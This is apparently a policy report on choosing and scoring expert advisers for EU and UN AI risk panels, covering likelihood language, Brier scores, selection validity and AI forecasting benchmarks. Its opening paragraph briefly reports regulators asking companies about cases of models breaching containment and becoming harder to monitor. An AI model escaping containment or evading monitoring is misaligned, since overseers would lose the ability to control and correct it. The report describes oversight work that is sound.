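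After the meeting, panel members contributed questions to the AI Office's requests for information from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The office asked the companies to list every case in which a model had breached containment, say whether the EU was affected, and explain what they had changed. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). When the panel met again on 23 November, it was still deciding the scope of its first work on subjects such as cyber risk and loss of control.

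There is no public sign that the panel has issued a qualified alert, its formal warning to the AI Office, and the Commission's accounts of the two meetings mention none. The panel can issue one if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk or meets the Act's conditions for classification as a systemic risk, according to the European Commission's *Article 90*. The AI Office must then process the alert within two weeks and either take action or close it, according to SpringLex's *Article 19 Handling of qualified alerts* (2025).

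The absence of an alert doesn't mean the panel thought the models were safe. An alert can lead to a request for information, among other actions, and the AI Office was already sending those requests, so members may have thought an alert would add nothing. Or they may have lacked a majority for one.

Even a long series of alerts would be hard to score, because a warning that prevents harm can look like a false alarm. A panel that never issued an alert would appear right every year until something went badly wrong.

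### Defined likelihood terms

Most of these statements lack a date, a probability or both, and some contain a hedge, most often "could", that fits any outcome. Bengio and colleagues also report that companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests "could not rule out" that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. That was a sensible reason for caution, but almost any later finding about the models would be compatible with it.

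The IPCC has dealt with part of this problem by giving its authors fixed meanings for words about likelihood. The table shows the main terms and the range of Brier scores each would receive if the event happened and if it did not.

| Term | Probability | Score if it happens | Score if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% | 0–0.0001 | 0.98–1 |
| Very likely | 90–100% | 0–0.01 | 0.81–1 |
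| Likely | 66–100% | 0–0.12 | 0.44–1 |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% | 0.12–0.45 | 0.11–0.44 |
| Unlikely | 0–33% | 0.45–1 | 0–0.11 |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% | 0.81–1 | 0–0.01 |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% | 0.98–1 | 0–0.0001 |

The ranges are wide, but they can still be used to identify a panel that is often wrong. Suppose a panel calls ten unrelated events "likely" and only three happen. If each had a 66% chance, three or fewer would happen only about 2% of the time, so the panel was probably overconfident. Excessive caution is harder to detect. If all ten happened, the panel could say it meant 95%, because "likely" covers everything up to 100%.

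Fixed terms alone would not make a statement such as AI "will likely automate a wide range of cognitive tasks" scorable, because it lacks a date and a threshold. The IPCC can make scorable statements more easily because it can often refer to a measured quantity, such as average global temperature, over a stated period.

### Is it fair to score a synthesis?

An author of one of these reports could object that a synthesis is meant to describe the evidence, not to predict. Bengio and colleagues call theirs "a synthesis of the existing research". If the studies disagree or do not exist, an honest summary has to say so, and a probability might suggest knowledge that nobody has. On this view, the statement about progress to 2030 fairly describes a field in which nobody knew what would happen.

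This is a good defence of many individual sentences. It also suggests that a better test of a synthesis is whether independent reviewers who read the same studies would agree with the summary. An edition could pass that test and still be out of date three months later.

But it doesn't justify leaving out probabilities altogether. The IPCC also produces syntheses, and it attaches likelihoods where its authors think the evidence is good enough. Bengio and colleagues partly accept the point, since they used outside forecasts in the 2026 edition. If the experts don't estimate what comes next, officials will have to.

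### Why the record can't compare selection methods

Even if every statement had a date and a probability, the record could not yet show whether having a government choose the chair leads to better judges than an open call. The UN and EU panels were both less than a year old in December 2026. Suppose one panel's Brier scores were 0.05 lower than another's on average, and the gap typically varied by 0.2 from question to question. Researchers would need about 125 unrelated questions answered by both panels to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and so far the panels have no scored questions in common.

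That comparison also couldn't isolate the effect of selection, because the two panels differ in other ways. The UK institute can test models before their release, whereas most members of the UN panel work part-time from what others publish. If the institute proved more accurate, its access might be the reason. Researchers would need several panels chosen by each method, all with the same job and the same information.

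The bodies also share people. Bengio is on all three international ones, so a direct government appointment and two open calls led to the same person. If Bengio's judgement proves excellent, that will count in favour of all of these selection methods. Less prominent people overlap too. Merlin Stein and Jamie Bernardi, for example, are among the contributors listed in the AI Security Institute's Trends Report, and they also reviewed the 2026 International AI Safety Report.

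Outsiders also cannot tell from the published text who judged well. Bengio and colleagues state that their report does not necessarily represent the views of the chair or of any individual writer or adviser. That is reasonable for a document with more than 100 contributors, but if one of its predictions fails, readers will not know which contributors had expected it to fail.

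## How could governments select for judgement, and what would it cost?

Governments that want to know which of their advisers judge well will have to collect the evidence themselves. They could test candidates before appointing them, or score members' judgements while they serve. Two opportunities will come when the EU panel's first two-year terms end in June 2028 and the UN panel's three-year terms end in February 2029.

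### What better selection is worth

The gain from taking the highest-rated applicants is selection validity times their average advantage in ratings. On a bell curve, that advantage depends only on the share of applicants chosen:

Average advantage in ratings = height of the bell curve at the cut-off ÷ share chosen

The EU chose 60 of 1,000 applicants. If applicants' scores are normally distributed and the highest scorers are chosen, the cut-off is 1.55 standard deviations above average. Dividing the curve's height at that point (0.1191) by the share chosen (0.06) shows that those chosen would score, on average, 1.99 standard deviations above the mean for all applicants. For the UN, which chose 40 of 2,600, the same calculation gives 2.52.

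National limits reduce the gain. Suppose the EU's 1,000 applicants included 70 from each of ten large countries, five from each of 20 small ones and 200 from elsewhere. If the Commission took the best three from each large country, the best one from each small country and the best ten from elsewhere, the average advantage in ratings would fall from 1.99 to about 1.75.

The table shows how much better the selected members' judgement would be than the average applicant's, in standard deviations. The validities are illustrative because nobody has measured them for these panels.

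| Selection | Validity 0.1 | Validity 0.3 | Validity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN, no national limits | 0.25 | 0.76 | 1.26 |
| EU, no national limits | 0.20 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| EU, with national limits | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.88 |

Limits on nationality do little harm in this example. If the validity were 0.3, raising it to 0.34 would make up for them. A government can therefore keep these limits and still gain a lot from measuring judgement better.

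### A short test for the shortlist

The Commission could use CVs to cut the 1,000 applicants to a shortlist of 180, then test only those people and give the 60 places to the top scorers. On average, this top third would score 1.09 standard deviations above the shortlist's mean. If the one-hour test described in *The Forecasting Proficiency Test* had a validity of 0.5 among such capable people, the 60 would be about 0.55 standard deviations better at forecasting than the average person on the shortlist. A typical member would forecast better than about 71% of the shortlist.

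The test would take 180 hours of applicants' time in total, and its forecasting questions would need about a month to resolve. The wait need not delay the EU, which took more than eight months to announce its panel after applications closed. The UN took only about three months, so seed questions would suit it better, because organisers can mark them immediately. But the people best placed to write good seed questions work at AI safety institutes, which only some governments have.

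Candidates taking the test at home could now cheat by submitting an AI system's answers, because AI systems forecast about as well as the best people on many questions. Organisers would have to supervise the test, which is harder for the UN than for the EU because the UN has applicants in over 140 countries.

### Structured interviews and work samples

Employers have studied many more selection methods than governments have. Schmidt (1998) summarised 85 years of research on how well 19 methods predict job performance. *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) argues that researchers had often overcorrected for restriction of range, which made many methods look better than they are. The table gives the old and new estimates of validity. Validity varies between workplaces, so the last column gives the level it should exceed in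 about nine out of ten.

| Method | 1998 estimate | Revised estimate | Exceeded in nine settings out of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.18 |
| Job knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.23 |
| Work sample | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 | −0.01 |
| Years of experience | 0.18 | 0.07 | −0.07 |

In a structured interview, every candidate answers the same questions, and the interviewers mark the answers against a scale written beforehand. In an unstructured interview, the interviewers ask whatever they like. If the revised validities held for advisers, choosing 60 people from a shortlist of 180 by structured interview would give an advantage of 0.46 standard deviations, compared with 0.21 for unstructured interviews. With two interviewers and an hour for each candidate, either kind would take 360 hours of staff time, about ten weeks' work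 for one person. For structured interviews, someone must also write the questions and the scale.

These figures may not apply to judgement of AI risk, because doing a job well involves much more than judging accurately. *Revisiting predictor criterion construct congruence* (2023) adds that interviews can measure almost any skill or trait. Interviewers who ask about leadership will probably select for leadership. To assess judgement, they could ask candidates to describe a prediction they got wrong, what they changed afterwards, and what they would expect to see by 2028 if their present view of AI risk were mistaken.

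A work sample could at least show whether a candidate notices a weak study, which forecasting questions and publication lists do not. A panel that synthesises research could give each candidate three conflicting studies of whether AI helps novices in a laboratory, and an hour to write a summary with probabilities. Two people would mark the summaries without knowing who wrote them.

Sackett and colleagues note that candidates can practise for work samples and knowledge tests more easily than for tests of general ability. They see this as an advantage, since employers can tell people how to improve. Practice is harmless if it teaches candidates to weigh studies or check how often similar events have happened. But candidates could also memorise leaked answers, so the organisers would need new material for each intake.

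The selection method also affects the mix of people chosen. In the data that Sackett and colleagues collected, White people outscored Black people by an average of 0.67 standard deviations on work samples but only 0.23 in structured interviews. Anyone selecting a panel to represent many countries should check for similar gaps between regions, or between native and non-native English speakers, before relying on any test.

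### Forecasters beside domain experts

A government could appoint a few people who have already demonstrated forecasting skill instead of testing scientists for it. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament gives some idea of what this would achieve. On its four resolved questions about AI test scores and competitions, the superforecasters' probabilities had an average Brier score of 0.82 and the experts' had 0.58, where lower is better. Averaging the two groups' probabilities would have given 0.69.

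The mixture would therefore have done worse than the experts alone. But nobody knew in 2022 which group would be closer, and the superforecasters were closer on the climate questions. A mixed panel keeps a government from relying entirely on the wrong group, but it does not protect against mistakes that both groups make, such as underestimating AI progress.

Skilled forecasters could also help the scientists turn vague concerns into questions with dates and thresholds, without holding seats themselves. According to the European Commission, the EU panel can hold hearings with outsiders if it publishes the conclusions. Governments can also hire forecasters for particular questions. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) estimates that a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks to work on a problem. That is cheap by government standards, but hired forecasters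 would not take part when the panel decides which questions matter.

### Publishing private estimates

Panel members could privately write down probabilities before discussing each report, as in structured elicitation. The panel could then publish the final estimates without names. In the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, experts typically spent about eight minutes on a question. At that rate, ten questions would take each member of the EU panel about 80 minutes, or about 80 hours in total for all 60 members.

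The EU panel could do this through its rules of procedure, without a new law. The secretariat proposes the rules, and members adopt them by simple majority with the secretariat's agreement. Members must review the rules at least every two years. The Commission's AI Office and its research service jointly provide the secretariat, so the Commission could either propose the change or block it.

The strongest reason not to publish the numbers is that people might misuse them. If 58 members put the risk of a serious incident at 2% and two put it at 60%, some newspapers will report that EU experts fear a 60% risk. Publishing the full distribution of estimates, with a short explanation from members at each end, would make that harder but not impossible. Some members may also think that any number for a poorly understood risk is misleading. They could give a wide range, or decline to answer and say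 why. It would be useful for a minister to know what share declined.

### Scoring members before renewal

If the secretariat kept a record of who made each estimate, it could score members as the outcomes became known. The Brier score suits this because, as Mellers and colleagues explain, it gives forecasters an incentive to report what they believe. Lower scores are better, and a member who thinks an event has a 70% chance has an expected score of 0.21 if they say 70%, but 0.25 if they exaggerate to 90%.

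That incentive weakens if the Commission renews only the top scorers, because a member may then do better by taking an extreme position and hoping to be lucky. Using scores to identify members who are clearly and repeatedly inaccurate, and ignoring small differences among the rest, would be safer.

Small differences would mostly be luck anyway. Suppose members' true average Brier scores vary with a standard deviation of 0.03, and luck adds a standard deviation of 0.2 on any one question. Over n unrelated questions:

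Correlation between measured and true accuracy = √[0.03² ÷ (0.03² + 0.2² ÷ n)]

This gives a correlation of 0.32 for five questions, 0.56 for 20 and 0.76 for 60. If EU members began answering five questions a month in January 2027, they would have answered 75 by the end of March 2028, and perhaps 60 of those would have resolved. The real correlation would be lower than 0.76 if many questions concerned the same trend, so the questions should cover regulation, crime and company behaviour as well as test scores.

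Scoring need not discourage warnings, because the Brier penalty for a cautious warning is very small. A member who gives a disaster a 10% chance loses only 0.01 points if it does not happen, while one who gives it no chance loses a full point if it does. The secretariat should not score questions where the panel's own advice probably changed the outcome.

Paying all 60 EU members the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel's maximum rate of $2,000 a year would cost $120,000 a year, plus the cost of writing and settling the questions.

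### AI forecasts as a standard to beat

A panel that publishes probabilities should also be able to show that its probabilities are better than a machine's. ForecastBench, an ongoing test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares superforecasters with machines. Half of its questions come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and a computer generates the rest from databases on subjects such as share prices and armed conflicts.

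AI systems have quickly caught up with human superforecasters. Earlier in 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* reported that superforecasters led by 0.017 Brier points, about a year of AI progress. The institute expected the gap to close in November. By July, several systems were already statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, according to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The best, from the company Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions.

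Those market scores need careful reading because everyone on the main leaderboard could see the market's price when they answered. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) calculated what a forecaster would score by copying that price. On ForecastBench's scale, which is based on the square root of the Brier score and adjusted for difficulty, an uninformed guess scores 50 and a perfect forecaster scores 100.

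| Forecaster | Score on market questions |
|---|---|
| The institute's own AI models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Copying the price | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi AI's system | 76.6 |

Of the 527 entries Dominus tested, 442 did clearly worse than the market. Only Cassi's system and the superforecasters seemed to add any information to the market price. This matters for advisory bodies because many of their questions, such as how often a safeguard will fail, have no market price to start from.

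The human scores are also old. They come from 39 superforecasters who answered once, in July 2024, and only 57 of their market questions have resolved. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the forecasters worked largely alone, although superforecasters do better when they discuss questions and update their answers. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has a commercial interest in the comparison, but the randomised experiments on teams support its point. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

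Recent results elsewhere also suggest that professionals and AI systems perform at a similar level. In the summer 2026 contest that Wilson describes, the two teams were almost level, though four of the ten professionals beat every individual AI system. Professionals took six of the top ten places, down from nine the season before.

AI forecasts are therefore a demanding standard for ordinary short-run questions, and an inexpensive one. A panel could put its questions to several systems and publish their median beside its members' estimates. Members would need to answer first, since anyone who sees a good forecast can score well by copying it. Once the questions resolved, the panel's contribution would be:

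Panel's added accuracy = AI systems' Brier score − panel's Brier score

A panel could score below zero on this measure and still be useful, because forecasting is only part of its job. But a minister would know not to rely on its probabilities.

Conditional questions, such as how much a new rule would reduce the risk of an incident, are one of two kinds on which expert panels have a better chance of forecasting better than AI systems. Alexander reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier, and that experts still think the systems trail top superforecasters. Even a correct conditional forecast can mislead people about causes. If governments tend to pass strict rules after serious incidents, for example, strict rules may be correlated with more incidents without causing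 them. The institute studies this problem with the strategy game Freeciv, because researchers can replay a saved game with one thing changed and observe the effect.

The other kind is questions about AI itself. In summer 2026, according to Alexander, top human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem that year. OpenAI published a solution to one in September. A panel of AI specialists ought to be able to improve on that forecast.

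### Would good candidates refuse?

Senior scientists may not want to sit a test or have officials track how often their opinions prove right. A professor who has won many prizes might find it insulting, or fear that a poor result would leak.

A government can estimate how many withdrawals it could tolerate if it added a test. Suppose a test raised the validity of the EU's selection from 0.2 to 0.4, but half of the 1,000 applicants withdrew. Ignoring national limits, the 60 chosen from the remaining 500 would be 0.67 standard deviations better at judging than the average of that pool. Without the test, the 60 chosen from all 1,000 would be 0.40 standard deviations above their pool's average. The test would therefore be worthwhile unless the applicants who withdrew were, on average, more than about half a standard deviation better at judging than those who stayed. A gap that large seems unlikely,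 given how weakly reputation predicts accuracy. But the calculation leaves out rare knowledge. If the only applicant who understood how to measure training compute withdrew, the panel could lose more than it gained.

Many eminent people agree to be scored, including the highly cited researchers on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. But joining that panel didn't put a public appointment at risk, and others declined. A government could make its test less threatening by keeping individual results confidential and using them only to choose between candidates who already meet the standard for expertise.

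### Distant risks and authority

Governments cannot use short-run forecasting records to settle whose estimate of extinction risk to believe. Selecting advisers by these records would instead give them better judgement about the next few years, which is still valuable for most decisions a regulator makes.

A panel chosen only for accuracy might also lack authority with governments. If the UN had picked the top 40 scorers in the Good Judgment Project, most members would have been American men, and many of the 117 countries that voted for the current panel would probably have rejected the list.

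A test can avoid this problem if selectors use it within the existing limits on nationality, for example to choose among several qualified candidates from one country. It might also help the UN's legitimacy, because a published marking scheme would partly answer the United States' complaint about transparency. But governments could also argue about the test itself, including its language and who wrote the questions.

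### The appointments in 2028 and 2029

The first EU call opened almost a year before the Commission announced the panel. On the same timetable, the next call would open around June 2027, so the Commission has only a few months to decide whether to include a test or a structured interview. It could also state that years of scored forecasts count towards the required experience and scientific impact, which would make it easier for a superforecaster to qualify.

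Scoring of current members would have to start soon for the results to be useful in 2028. The Commission should tell them at the start how it will use the results, because members who joined under one set of rules could reasonably object to losing their places under another.

The EU is also unusually well placed to test its own selection. According to the European Commission, applicants who met the criteria but did not get a place go on a reserve list for the panel's whole term. If 60 of them answered the same questions as the 60 members, the Commission would have about an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation in measured accuracy between the two groups. If the members did no better, the Commission would have reason to doubt that its way of choosing among qualified applicants improves forecasting.

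The UN has more time. If it repeats its first timetable, applications will open in September 2028, and the Secretary-General will recommend 40 people the following February. Reviewers could shortlist 120 candidates and, in November, give them supervised seed questions based on unpublished results from national institutes. Those institutes belong to a few mostly rich governments, so some countries might suspect them of helping their own candidates. The UN could reduce that risk by collecting many more questions than it needs from institutes in several regions, then drawing the final set at random on the day of the test.
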